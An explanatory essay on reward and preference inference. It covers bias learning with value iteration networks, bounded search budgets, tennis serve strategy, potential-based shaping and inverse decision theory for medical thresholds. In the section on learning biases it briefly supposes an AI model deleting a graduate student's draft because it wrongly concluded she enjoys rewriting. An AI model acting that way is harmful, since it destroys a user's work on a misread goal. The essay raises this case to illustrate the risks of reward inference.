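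If someone deciding whether to move to another country were exactly indifferent, an extra £100 for moving should decide the matter. If she has no way to weigh freedom against security, the £100 may make no difference. No utility function can represent this, because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If such people split evenly between the two countries, an observer using a softmax model would infer indifference and wrongly expect £100 to make them favour moving. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found gaps like this in people's preferences, so utility functions are at best approximations.

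They also argue that people often construct their preferences when they have to choose. In their model, a person first evaluates the options by separate standards, then weighs the standards against each other where possible, and then decides. The reasons for a choice matter because they determine what the person will want next. A woman who drinks tea because it helps her sleep and one who drinks it for the taste may have made identical choices, but they will react differently to decaffeinated coffee.

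This criticism changes what the observer should look for but doesn't make it easier to find. A model with several standards and a rule for weighing them has more unknowns than a single reward function, so more explanations will fit the same behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem for utility functions. If utility can depend on a whole sequence of actions, someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges might assign a utility of one to that exact sequence, which is the same as the greedy explanation.

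Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may reveal too little about people's standards, and suggest that language models could learn what words like "helpful" mean from human writing. This would give the observer new evidence, but the observer would still have to assume that people's words express what they value. A single scale of value is probably good enough for choices between tea and coffee. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would restrict reward learning to narrow tasks of that kind, where people are willing to trade one value off against another.

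## Learning an unknown bias with a neural network

An observer who can't list a person's biases in advance could try to learn them from examples. This approach still needs assumptions, because behaviour alone cannot show which choices are mistakes, but they can be weaker than assuming a specific bias. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this approach in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*.

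They give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects to need two weeks, and misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner. An observer who models her errors as softmax noise has no reason to prefer that explanation to its reverse, that she overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias could be worse. An observer who attributes her lateness to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing late into the night. An AI assistant that acted on this conclusion might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

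### What the observer has to assume

Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. They implement this assumption by using one neural network as the planner for every task. Trained networks tend to learn fairly simple rules, so the network is unlikely to plan differently for each task. The assumption is still strong, because people have rules of thumb for particular tasks.

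It also does not rule out that someone pursues the opposite of what they want in every task. To exclude that, the observer must either know the reward in some tasks or assume the person is close to optimal.

Experimenters can come close to knowing someone's reward exactly. In an interview with Shah, Filan (2020) mentions studies that pay people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of the prize, so by the usual theory they are worth exactly twice as much as one. This works only if people weigh small chances correctly, which they are known not to do.

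### A planner made of network layers

The tasks are walks on a grid, where some squares carry rewards or penalties. The standard way to find the best walk is value iteration, which works out how much each square is worth as a place to be. Suppose one square has a reward of 10, the walk ends there, and each step of delay cuts a reward's value by 10%. In the first round of calculation, that square gets a value of 10. In the second, its neighbours get 9, and in the third, their neighbours get 8.1. Once the values have spread across the grid, the best move from any square is towards the most valuable neighbour. In general, each round computes

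V_new(s) = max over a of [ r(s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) × V_old(s′) ],

where r(s) is the reward on square s, γ is the discount (0.9 here), and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that move a leads from s to s′.

*Value Iteration Networks* (2016) turns these rounds into layers of a neural network. Each layer slides a small block of weights across the map to calculate the value of each move from every square, then keeps the highest value for each square. Training sets the weights, so they can represent a mistaken view of the world. For an overconfident walker, for example, the weights would understate the chance of slipping sideways.

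A computer can also calculate how a small change in any weight or reward would alter the predicted moves. The observer can therefore adjust either the planner or the rewards, holding the other fixed, until the predicted moves match the person's behaviour.

If the observer knows some of the rewards, the method has two steps:

1. On the tasks with known rewards, adjust the planner until it reproduces what the person did.
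2. Freeze the planner. On the other tasks, adjust the rewards until the planner reproduces what the person did there.

If the observer knows none of them, the method starts from an optimal planner instead:

1. Make up maps and rewards, compute the best behaviour for each, and train the planner to reproduce it.
2. Use this planner to make a first estimate of the person's rewards.
3. Adjust the planner and the rewards together until they fit the person's behaviour.

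Only the starting point of training reflects the assumption that the person is close to optimal. Filan objected that the strength of this assumption then depends on incidental choices, such as how long the training runs. Shah agreed that a penalty for moving away from the optimal planner would probably be easier to control.

### Twelve simulated walkers

Shah and colleagues tested both methods on random 14×14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. They simulated twelve human demonstrators. One was optimal, two were hyperbolic discounters (one naive and one sophisticated), one was myopic and looked only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident that its moves would succeed, and one was underconfident. The other six repeated these with softmax noise added.

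Each demonstrator provided 8,000 demonstrations, each recording what he would do on every square of one grid. The method with known rewards learned the planner from 7,000 of them and inferred the rewards for the remaining 1,000. The score was the share of the attainable reward that a perfect planner would collect using the inferred rewards. For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same network to imitate optimal or softmax walkers, then inferred rewards without adapting it to the demonstrator.

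The table gives average scores, along with how often each version predicted a demonstrator's next move on new grids.

| Planner | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimality | 87% | 47% | 67.0% | 59% |
| Network, assumes softmax | 75% | 85% | 79.7% | 59% |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 89.5% | 60% |
| Network, learned from an optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86.4% | 61% |
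| Network, learned without that start | 3% | 3% | 2.6% | 69% |
| Exact value iteration | 96% | 48% | 71.9% | 24% |

Both learning methods beat both standard assumptions on average, but mostly because they adapted to noise. Five of the six noise-free demonstrators had a systematic bias, and for that group, learning the planner did no better than assuming optimality. An observer who knew only which demonstrators were noisy would have averaged 85.7% by assuming softmax for those and optimality for the rest.

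The best evidence that the network learned a systematic bias comes from the two noisy hyperbolic discounters. With known rewards, it scored 98.5% and 98.8% on them, compared with 77.3% and 74.5% for the softmax assumption. When it started from an optimal planner instead, it scored 75.8% and 77.0%, about the same as softmax.

Most biases are also fairly harmless in these grids. A walker can go to the most valuable square and stay there, so a high score depends mainly on finding that square, and a demonstrator who reaches it by a foolish route still reveals where it is.

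Shah told Filan he had expected known rewards to help much more than they did. Known rewards made the results worse for the overconfident demonstrators, with or without noise. Shah and colleagues suggest that this method does less well because it doesn't start with an optimal planner, which is a good first guess for most of these demonstrators.

By 2020 Shah mostly agreed with Filan that softmax is a reasonable model when the observer doesn't know the bias, because it makes better actions more likely and rules no action out. He still expected that an observer using it would mistake systematic errors for preferences.

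### Good predictions from a wrong reward

Without the optimal start, the learned rewards were almost useless. This version scored 2.6%, while a walker pursuing random goals would score about 0% because the rewards on the grids were roughly balanced between good and bad. Yet it predicted the moves of each of the twelve demonstrators better than any other version did.

This happens because training measures only how well the planner and the rewards together reproduce the behaviour. A wrong reward can therefore predict well when paired with a planner whose errors offset it, but anyone who plans with that reward will go to the wrong places.

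Testing on new data, the usual safeguard in machine learning, would not have caught the problem. Shah and colleagues measured the predictions on grids with the walls moved and the rewards unchanged, and the most accurate version was useless for helping.

A model could also predict moves poorly and still recover most of the reward. For the optimal demonstrator, exact value iteration recovered 98.1% of the attainable reward but predicted only 26% of his moves, compared with 20% for guessing among the five possible moves. Several moves are often equally good, so an observer can know where someone is going and still fail to predict the next step.

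### The cost of an approximate planner

The 98.1% also shows how much the network loses by planning only approximately. For the same optimal demonstrator, the learned planners scored 86.9% with known rewards and 88.5% from an optimal start. (The 88.5% comes from the paper's full results. The main text gives 86.2%, which the full results list for a variant that adjusts the planner and the rewards in turn.) Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias.

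That is true of the demonstrators without noise. With them, the exact planner averaged 96%, even though most were biased. With noisy demonstrators it averaged only 48%, so across all twelve demonstrators it did worse than either learned planner. A simple exact model therefore seems preferable only if it gets the noise roughly right. Shah told Filan that an exact softmax planner would have done better than the network trained to imitate one, but the published comparison doesn't include an exact softmax planner.

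Part of the loss may come from the network having only ten rounds of value iteration, which Shah thought was too few for optimal planning on these grids. Networks of this kind have since become much deeper. The one in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) solves 100×100 mazes, which can take thousands of planning steps. It is an open question whether the extra depth would also improve reward inference.

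Schwarzer and colleagues removed the planner. They trained a network on 5,000 examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, so that it learned to predict rewards directly from behaviour. On Shah and colleagues' benchmark, the network scored close to the maximum for every kind of demonstrator. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that the older method did worse because it had to learn an approximate planner and then work backwards through it.

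Their method can also interpret behaviour that isn't an attempt at the task. In one simulation, a robot arm only gestured towards where an object should go. A second robot, trained on the rewards inferred from these gestures, closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. The method also worked when the arm reached for the mirror image of its target, because consistently reversed behaviour can be interpreted after enough examples with known rewards.

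The difficulty with this method lies in the examples it learns from. The robot experiments mostly used 1,280 tasks with 100 demonstrations each. The method also assumes that people behave the same way in the examples as they do when the observer later relies on the method. Where the examples left gaps, the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks that a robot could exploit.

### Inferring how far someone looks ahead

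An observer could instead assume that people plan sensibly but stop early. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer both what a person wants and how much they search before acting.

In one example, someone in a maze prefers an orange star to a blue one and goes to the orange star when the route is easy to find. In a second maze the orange star is no further away, but the route is harder to work out, and she settles for the blue one. A limit on her search can explain the difference, but softmax can't, because its probabilities depend only on how good each option really is, which hasn't changed.

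The model averages over the possible budgets b:

P(action) = Σ P(b | person) × P(action | reward, search stopped after b steps).

This is quick to compute for any search that improves an answer step by step, because a 20-step search also produces the answer for every smaller budget.

Jacob and colleagues first simulated five maze walkers that planned exactly as their model assumed, with budgets from 1 to 20 steps. The model predicted 44% of the walkers' moves, and softmax predicted 20%. The model recovered the budgets almost perfectly, so the researchers attribute its remaining errors to wrong estimates of the walkers' rewards.

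The gains almost disappeared with real people. In chess, the model predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% for an alternative model that varies how heavily players rely on their first impression of a position. In a game where one player describes a colour and another has to pick it out, the model was 0.1 points better than softmax when the researchers grouped players by skill, and 0.8 points worse when they grouped rounds by difficulty.

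The inferred budgets made sense, since they were larger for stronger chess players and in slower games. But everyone in these games has the same known aim, so the results don't show that the method can discover an unknown aim.

Limited attention can also cause mistakes. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 drivers who tended to overlook certain kinds of object, and tried to infer these tendencies from their driving. A tendency to ignore traffic cones was easier to detect than a tendency to ignore parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was ten times as large, so drivers usually noticed parked cars despite the bias, and the bias less often affected their driving.

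### Tests on real people

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, used known rewards to infer what 12 people believed about the physics of Lunar Lander, a video game in which players land a spacecraft between two flags. They knew where each player was trying to land, so they could look for the version of the physics that would make the player's moves sensible. The players acted as though the game ran more slowly than it did.

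The system then took each player's input, inferred where the player expected that input to send the craft, and chose the action that would actually send it there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less, which is good evidence that the inferred beliefs were useful. Reddy and colleagues also found that such beliefs help an observer infer unknown rewards, but they tested this only in simulation.

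They also assume that a player's beliefs stay the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* notes that earlier methods for modelling people's mistakes generally make this assumption, which would fail for a beginner who improves with every landing.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) come closer to Shah and colleagues' original aim, because they infer both a reward and a limitation from people's behaviour. They used records of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated motorway. Their model has several planners that share one reward but count it over different numbers of future steps. Another network sets each planner's weight in each situation.

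This raised the share of correctly predicted actions from 55% to 65% for pedestrians and from 63% to 72% for drivers, compared with a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. A network that imitated people without using a reward did better still, at 69% for pedestrians and 79% for drivers.

That doesn't make the reward useless, as Shah and colleagues' results show. For pedestrians, the inferred reward favoured walking forward over standing still in all ten types of situation that Kim and colleagues compared, although people more often stood still in six of them. This is plausible for someone waiting for a gap in the traffic to cross. But the standard method inferred much the same preference, and across all actions the two methods' rewards correlated at about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Modelling foresight considerably improved the predictions but had much less effect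 on the inferred preferences.

Two methods can agree and both be wrong, so testing their accuracy requires people whose reward is known but hidden from the method. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports such a test with seven people, who each acted on five assigned reward functions in a grid world. When the observer learned from demonstrations, estimating β from a person's behavior on four of the reward functions led to better inferences about the fifth than fixing β at 1. This test involved learning one number about each person, whereas Shah and colleagues tried to learn the whole planner.

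## Inferring tennis players' beliefs when their goal is known

Reddy and colleagues could work out what Lunar Lander players believed about the game because they knew where each player was trying to land. Professional tennis allows a similar inference outside the laboratory. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses it as an example of a choice where the observer can reasonably treat the reward as known, with the server getting 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. If he regularly picks a serve that wins less often than another he could have hit, he is presumably either wrong about his chances or planning badly.

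In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) studied how well top players choose where to aim their serves. One player serves for a whole game, which he wins by taking at least four points and at least two more than his opponent. He can aim each serve to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body, and he gets a second try if the first serve misses. If he always served the same way, the receiver would soon learn to expect it, so servers mix the three. If a server mixes them as well as possible, all three must win equally often, because otherwise he could gain by using the best one slightly more.

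### The economists' version of inverse reinforcement learning

Anderson and colleagues use a dynamic discrete choice model, which is the economists' counterpart of inverse reinforcement learning. It extends McFadden's random utility models from single choices to sequences, where each choice affects what the person can do next. The value of action a in state s is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)],

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, V(s′) is the value of being there, and γ is the discount factor. As in McFadden's models, her choices are softmax in Q if each Q gets an extreme-value random addition, which she can see and the observer can't.

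Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that this predicts exactly the same behaviour as a standard machine-learning model in which the person has no hidden reasons but gets a bonus for being unpredictable. Researchers use the two for different purposes. Economists have used such a model to predict what would happen if Denmark cut its high tax on new cars, while Google researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips to recommend better routes.

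In the tennis model, the state consists of the score, whether this is a first or second serve, and the directions of the last two first serves, which may affect both players' timing. There are 298 states. For each direction, the server's beliefs are the probabilities he assigns to the serve landing in and to winning the rally if it does.

### What better aim would be worth

Anderson and colleagues downloaded records of 3,587 matches, with 548,302 serves, from the Match Charting Project, an online database where volunteers record matches shot by shot. Their main results cover ten server-receiver pairings on hard courts, all between former world number ones. Most pairings had too few games to estimate every state separately, so they used 32 numbers to describe how serves turned out and 12 to describe where the server aimed.

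They then worked backwards from the end of the game to find the best serve direction in every state, assuming the receiver would not react. They also calculated how a server with correct beliefs would do if he planned only for the current point or the current serve. The table shows the estimated share of service games won.

| Server and receiver | Actual aim | Best for each serve | Best for each point | Best for the game |
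|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federer to Djokovic | 81.8% | 82.3% | 87.0% | 87.7% |
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71.2% | 85.5% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 71.7% | 84.5% | 86.0% | 86.9% |

These gains are large partly because small advantages add up over a game. A server who wins 50% of points wins 50% of games, but one who wins 55% of points wins 62.3% of games.

The gain was statistically significant in all ten pairings, but the true gains are probably smaller than those in the table. A strategy chosen because it looks best in noisy data will usually look better than it is. To check for this, Anderson and colleagues tested each strategy on 500 random variations of the estimated probabilities, and the gains persisted. However, the variations were centred on the same estimates used to choose the strategy, so they would share any chance patterns in the data. A stricter test would be to choose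 each strategy using some matches and score it on others.

The evidence against equal success also depends on whether the analysis includes the directions of earlier serves. When Anderson and colleagues left these out, they could reject equal success on each point for only two of the ten pairings. Yet in eight of the ten, they found no significant effect of those directions on how serves turned out. *Predicting Tennis Serve Directions with Machine Learning* (2026) reviews conflicting evidence on how well professionals mix their serves, including a study of more than 3,000 matches that supported equal win rates.

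### Wrong beliefs or short-sighted planning

To find out why players fell short, Anderson and colleagues fitted three models of a server who wants only to win. The server plans for the whole game in the first model, the current point in the second and the current serve in the third. In all three, he chooses by softmax, given his beliefs about how serves turn out.

The server's choices alone could not determine his beliefs. In each state, the observer sees how often he picks each of three directions, which gives two independent numbers. His beliefs about that state involve six numbers, because each direction has a chance of landing in and a chance of winning the rally. The researchers therefore assumed that beliefs follow a similar pattern across states, and fitted one set of probabilities to both the server's choices and the results of his serves. Fitting to the results keeps the inferred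 beliefs close to the true probabilities, while fitting to the choices shifts them towards beliefs that would explain where he aims.

If servers plan for the whole game, their choices usually make sense only if they are implausibly pessimistic. Nadal, for example, won 79% of his service games against Federer, but his aim would make sense only if he held beliefs implying that he would win 64%. The model in which the server plans for the point fitted best in four of the ten pairings, planning for the serve in three, and planning for the game in one. In the other two, a flexible description of the server's habits fitted better than all three. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the players' main problem is wrong beliefs, since a player with correct beliefs would lose almost nothing by planning one point at a time.

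The table supports this conclusion better for Nadal than for Federer. With correct beliefs, Nadal would win far more games against Djokovic even if he planned only one serve at a time, while Federer would gain half a percentage point. Federer's shortfall could therefore come from ignoring the second serve when he aims the first, even if his beliefs are correct.

The server may also know things that the observer doesn't. The data leave out the serve's speed and spin and the receiver's position, so a serve that looks like a mistake may have been a response to a receiver leaning the wrong way. Anderson and colleagues reply that their strategies win more often on average despite using less information than the players had. That is a good reply if the estimated gains are real, but it doesn't show that any particular serve was a mistake.

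### Why the observer cannot infer the goal as well

The server's goal would remain ambiguous even if an observer knew his beliefs, his discount factor and that he follows softmax, so an observer who tried to infer the goal along with the beliefs could not identify a single goal.

A server might not care about the final result, but enjoy each point exactly as much as it raises his chance of winning the game and suffer exactly as much as it lowers it. Over a game, these feelings add up to the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus his chance of winning at the start. Since his serves can't change that starting chance, he would serve exactly like someone who cares only about the result.

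To see this in general, set β to 1, so that V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s,a)) and the probability of action a is exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)). Give every state an arbitrary number Φ(s), and replace the reward with

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

Suppose this lowers the value of each state by Φ, so that V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s). Then

Q′(s,a) = r′(s,a) + γE[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = Q(s,a) − Φ(s),

because the two terms in Φ(s′) cancel. Every action in state s is now worth less by the same amount, Φ(s). This lowers V(s) by Φ(s), as supposed, and leaves every choice probability unchanged. Machine-learning researchers call this change to the reward potential-based shaping.

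For example, suppose a woman spends each hour at home or in the park, and at the start of each hour she can stay or walk to the other place. Staying in the park for an hour is worth 1 to her, everything else is worth 0, and γ is 0.9. Let Φ be 10 for the park and 0 for home. The reward for staying in the park becomes 1 + 9 − 10 = 0. The reward for walking to the park becomes 9, and the reward for walking home becomes −10.

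| Choice | How often | Likes the park | Likes the walk there | Log of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home: stay | 33.5% | 0 | 0 | −1.09 |
| At home: walk to the park | 66.5% | 0 | 9 | −0.41 |
| In the park: stay | 84.4% | 1 | 0 | −0.17 |
| In the park: walk home | 15.6% | 0 | −10 | −1.86 |

So a woman who gets nothing from the park, loves walking there and hates walking back would behave in exactly the same way.

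The last column is a reward function that the observer can always write down, because it is the logarithm of how often she makes each choice. If every state has a value of 0, Q is also the log of the policy. The exponentials of these logs are her choice probabilities, which sum to 1, so V = ln 1 = 0, as assumed. Softmax then returns the observed policy. Choosing Φ = V in the shaping formula gives this reward function. It resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy explanation, in which she wants to do whatever she does.

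### Predictions that survive

The three explanations make different predictions once her actions lead somewhere new. Suppose a free bus now takes everyone home after an hour in the park, so nobody who stays the hour has to walk back. If she likes the park, she would set out from home 59% of the time, less than before, because each trip now gives her only one hour there. If she likes the walk, she would set out 99% of the time, because she can avoid the walk home. The log of the policy predicts no change, because it gives every state a value of 0 wherever the actions lead.

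The three explanations still give the same predictions for some changes. If the park introduces an entry charge that takes 0.5 off the reward for walking there, all three predict that she will set out 63% of the time. The charge changes each version of the reward by the same amount and doesn't affect where her actions lead, so the terms in Φ still cancel. An observer can therefore predict the effect of a known charge or bonus without knowing which explanation is true. The effect of the bus is harder to predict because the bus changes the consequences of her choices. For the same reason, a self-driving car that learns its reward from city driving may do badly on country roads.

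One way to remove the ambiguity is to fix the reward of one action in every state. If the observer knows that staying at home and walking home are both worth 0, then Φ must be 0 in both places, and the only remaining explanation is that she likes the park. This method works only if the assumed rewards are correct. An observer who instead sets both "stay" actions to 0, perhaps because doing nothing seems neutral, will conclude that she likes the walk, and the model will still fit her behaviour perfectly. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a more plausible assumption in a study of people who read fiction in instalments, where the researchers set the value of giving up on a story to 0.

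Watching her in a second environment would also help. For instance, how often she sets out once the bus is running would show whether she likes the park or the walk. A tennis researcher can't easily change what a serve leads to, so Anderson and colleagues assume the players' goal and infer their beliefs.

### If players want more than to win

Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, uses the same database but makes the opposite assumption about professional tennis players. In that model, players judge their chances correctly and choose perfectly, but may enjoy winning a long rally more than winning with the serve alone. They choose how much risk to take on the serve, and a safer serve lands in more often but is easier to return.

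Suppose a risky second serve wins 30% of points outright and 20% after a rally, while a safe one wins 20% outright and 29% after a rally. The risky serve wins 50% of points in total and the safe one 49%. If the player values a point won outright at 1 and a point won after a rally at 1.2, the risky serve is worth 0.54 on average and the safe one 0.548, so he chooses the safe one.

Dupuy estimates that 119 of 151 players put extra value on winning rallies, 76 of them significantly so, and that only three put significantly less value on it. Playing purely to win would raise a player's chance of winning a point on serve by about 0.4 percentage points and of winning a match by 2.4. At the 2025 US Open, that would have been worth about $33,000 in expected prize money.

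These figures depend on assumptions about how the chance of winning changes with risk. Without those assumptions, the data determine the sign of the preference for only eight players. The evidence that players enjoy rallies, such as interviews and the large share of practice time they spend rallying, is also indirect. A player who overestimates the danger of a risky serve, or feels especially bad about missing both serves, would also play safe, and in Dupuy's model either would look like a liking for rallies.

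The same ambiguity affects where players aim. Suppose a server aims left and at the body equally often, although he wins 66% of points when he aims left and 63% when he aims at the body. If he wants only to win and there is no random error, he must believe that the two serves are equally good. But he might know the true figures and find serving left tiring enough to offset its advantage of three percentage points. His choices depend on his believed chance of winning minus a penalty for effort, so we can't tell from them alone whether he has a false belief or dislikes the extra effort.

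A wish to stay unpredictable has a similar effect. The tennis model already accounts for the server's need to keep the receiver guessing, which is why all serve directions should win equally often. But it treats winning the current game as the server's only goal. A server who is also thinking about the next set might choose a worse serve now to keep his opponent from learning his favourite.

Kang's equivalence lets us calculate how strong such a wish would have to be. Suppose a server wins 70% of points with one direction and 60% with another, and uses the better one 70% of the time. The log odds of his choosing the better direction are 0.85, and dividing by the 0.10 difference in his chance of winning gives β = 8.5. This value could reflect random influences on his choices, or a bonus for unpredictability with a weight of 1/8.5, about 0.12, where a point is worth 1. In either case his beliefs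 can be correct. Anderson and colleagues estimate that random influences are small, so their model attributes mixing mainly to beliefs that the directions are almost equally good.

An experiment in which a coach shows players their own win rates could help separate these explanations. Players with mistaken beliefs should change their serves, while those who enjoy rallies or want to stay unpredictable should mostly serve as before. Anderson and colleagues suggest a different trial, in which players try out the calculated strategies. That would show whether the strategies win more games, at least until receivers adapt, but not why the players weren't already using them.

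## Inferring how a doctor weighs two kinds of mistake

The tennis researchers assumed that players want to win and inferred their beliefs. An observer who already knows the probabilities can instead infer from people's decisions how much they mind each kind of mistake.

Suppose an emergency room doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack before she can be sure he is having one. She might treat him needlessly, or send him home and miss a heart attack. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) uses this example to work out how much can be inferred from such decisions about how she weighs the two mistakes.

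Inverse decision theory comes from medical statistics. Ordinary decision theory starts from probabilities and the loss assigned to each outcome, and finds the best decision. Medical researchers often struggle to put numbers on these losses, especially when they have to weigh patients' health against money. In *Inverse decision theory*, Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2006) therefore started from a strategy that doctors already accepted and looked for the losses that would make it the best one.

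In screening for precancerous lesions of the cervix, a woman with a positive smear test has a colposcopy, a close examination of the cervix. If that is positive too, she has a biopsy, and doctors treat her only if the biopsy is positive. In an early analysis, *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio*, Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2004) calculated that it would be better to skip the biopsy and treat straight after a positive colposcopy if treating a healthy woman were less than 1.4 times as bad as adding a biopsy. So if doctors are right to insist on the biopsy, needless treatment must be more than 1.4 times as bad as adding one.

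The inference fails if the doctors are wrong. The 2006 analysis supported the standard procedure, but in *Inverse decision theory with applications to screening and diagnosis* (Davies, Cox and colleagues, 2007), the same five researchers concluded that the procedure was probably not the best one, and that every woman with a positive smear should have a biopsy.

### A threshold for treatment

The doctor's decision can turn out in four ways, each with its own cost. Laidlaw and Russell show that these four costs can be reduced to one number, c, without changing what she should do. For ill and healthy patients separately, they subtract the cost of the right decision from the cost of the wrong one. They then scale the two differences to add up to 1, so that needless treatment has a cost of c and a missed heart attack has a cost of 1 − c. If a missed heart attack is nine times as bad as needless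 treatment, c is 0.1.

Let q be the probability that the patient is having a heart attack, given what the doctor knows about him. If she treats him, her expected cost is c(1 − q). If she doesn't, it is (1 − c)q. She should therefore treat him when

c(1 − q) ≤ (1 − c)q, which simplifies to q ≥ c.

A doctor with a c of 0.1 treats everyone whose probability of a heart attack is at least 10%. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) traces formal models of this kind of treatment choice to work by Pauker and Kassirer in 1975 and 1980.

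The observer uses the same rule to infer c from the doctor's choices. c is at most q for every patient the doctor treats and above q for every patient she sends home. If she treats a patient with q = 0.4 and sends home one with q = 0.05, c lies between 0.05 and 0.4. If she then treats a patient with q = 0.2, the upper limit drops to 0.2.

Clear cases don't narrow this range. If she treats a patient who is certainly having a heart attack, the observer learns only that c is at most 1, and if she sends home one who certainly isn't, the observer learns only that c is above 0. The observer already knew both facts. Laidlaw and Russell prove that if every case is clear, no method can reliably estimate c, however many decisions the observer sees. The same applies outside medicine. Nobody would quarantine a traveller whom a perfect test has cleared, but people who weigh freedom and public health differently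 might disagree about a traveller with symptoms and no test result.

This doctor's choices can reveal how strongly she feels about each kind of mistake even if they always match her preferences, because the stakes change by a known amount with each new patient. A tea drinker who never buys coffee doesn't reveal how strongly he prefers tea.

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) mentions potential-based shaping as an obstacle to inferring utilities from behaviour. Shaping doesn't affect c, because treating one patient doesn't influence who comes in next.

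### How many decisions the observer needs

To estimate c to within ε, it is enough to see one patient whose probability is less than ε below c and one whose probability is less than ε above it. Suppose that each of these two ranges contains at least a share p_c × ε of all patients, so that p_c measures how densely patients cluster around the threshold. The chance that m patients all fall outside one of the ranges is at most

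(1 − p_c ε)^m ≤ exp(−p_c ε m).

If the observer accepts a total chance of failure δ, each range can account for half of it. Setting exp(−p_c ε m) to at most δ/2 gives

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c ε).

If patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p_c is 1. To be 95% sure of estimating c to within ε = 0.05, the observer needs ln(40)/0.05 ≈ 73.8 decisions, which rounds up to 74. Halving ε to 0.025 doubles this to 148. Keeping ε at 0.05 but being 99% sure raises the number from 74 to only 106.

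Real patients are unlikely to be spread so evenly. If only 1% of patients fall in each five-point range next to the threshold, p_c is 0.2 and the observer needs 369 decisions.

The figure of 74 holds even if the observer picks the worst threshold that fits the decisions. If the probabilities are evenly spread, an observer who picks the midpoint of the possible range needs only about 30.

Laidlaw and Russell also prove a lower bound. For any method, there are problems in which it fails with probability greater than δ if it has fewer than ln(1/(2δ)) / (8 p_c ε) decisions. With the same numbers, this bound is 5.8 decisions. The two bounds differ by a factor of about 13 here, but both are proportional to 1/(p_c ε). A better method could therefore need fewer decisions, but doubling the precision would still require roughly twice as many.

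### A doctor who ignores part of the data

So far the doctor has made the best decisions she could with what she knew. Laidlaw and Russell also consider a doctor who ignores some of the available data but decides as well as she can with the rest. In a hectic emergency room, for example, she might look only at blood pressure and heart rate.

Suppose the observer knows that the doctor ignores the ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and that her patients fall into four groups: their blood pressure and heart rate are either worrying or reassuring, and their ECG is either normal or abnormal. The ECG is abnormal in a third of the patients with worrying readings and a fifth of those with reassuring ones.

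| Blood pressure and heart rate | ECG | Probability using all the data | Probability without the ECG | Decision if c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worrying | Abnormal | 50% | 20% | Treat |
| Worrying | Normal | 5% | 20% | Treat |
| Reassuring | Abnormal | 32% | 8% | Send home |
| Reassuring | Normal | 2% | 8% | Send home |

If the observer uses all the data, the doctor appears to treat patients with a 5% probability of disease and send home patients with a 32% probability, which no single value of c allows. If the observer leaves out the ECG, as the doctor does, her decisions imply that c is between 0.08 and 0.2.

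The formula for m still applies, except that p_c now counts the patients who are near the threshold when the observer leaves out the ECG. The proof also requires that raising c never turns a refusal into a treatment. This is always true of someone who ignores certain data and makes the best use of the rest.

An AI system that knows the doctor's c can make better decisions than she does by combining it with the ECG. It would treat the patients with a 32% probability, whom a system that imitated her would send home. Ignoring the ECG can even make her decisions more informative about c. If the ECG settled every case, the decisions of a doctor who read it would reveal nothing about c, but a doctor who ignored it would still be uncertain about some patients, and her decisions about them would reveal something about c.

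The observer can recover c because they know what form the mistake takes. Laidlaw and Russell show that assuming only that the doctor is close to optimal is not enough, because a badly placed threshold may raise her expected loss very little. For instance, if the probabilities are evenly spread and c is 0.5, a doctor who treated everyone above 45% would raise her expected loss by only 1%. An observer who saw that threshold, and assumed only that her expected loss was within 1% of the minimum, could not rule out that c was 0.5.

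### When the observer doesn't know what she ignores

An observer who suspects that the doctor ignores something, but doesn't know what, has to look for a set of data and a value of c that together reproduce all her decisions.

This can work because of the patients at the margin, whom the doctor treats but would send home if c were slightly higher. If she uses her data well, whatever they are, the share of these patients who are having heart attacks must be close to c. Suppose two explanations of her choices predict the same decision for almost every patient, and still do when both thresholds rise a little. Then they have nearly the same patients at the margin, so the heart attack rate among those patients, and therefore c, must be nearly the same in both.

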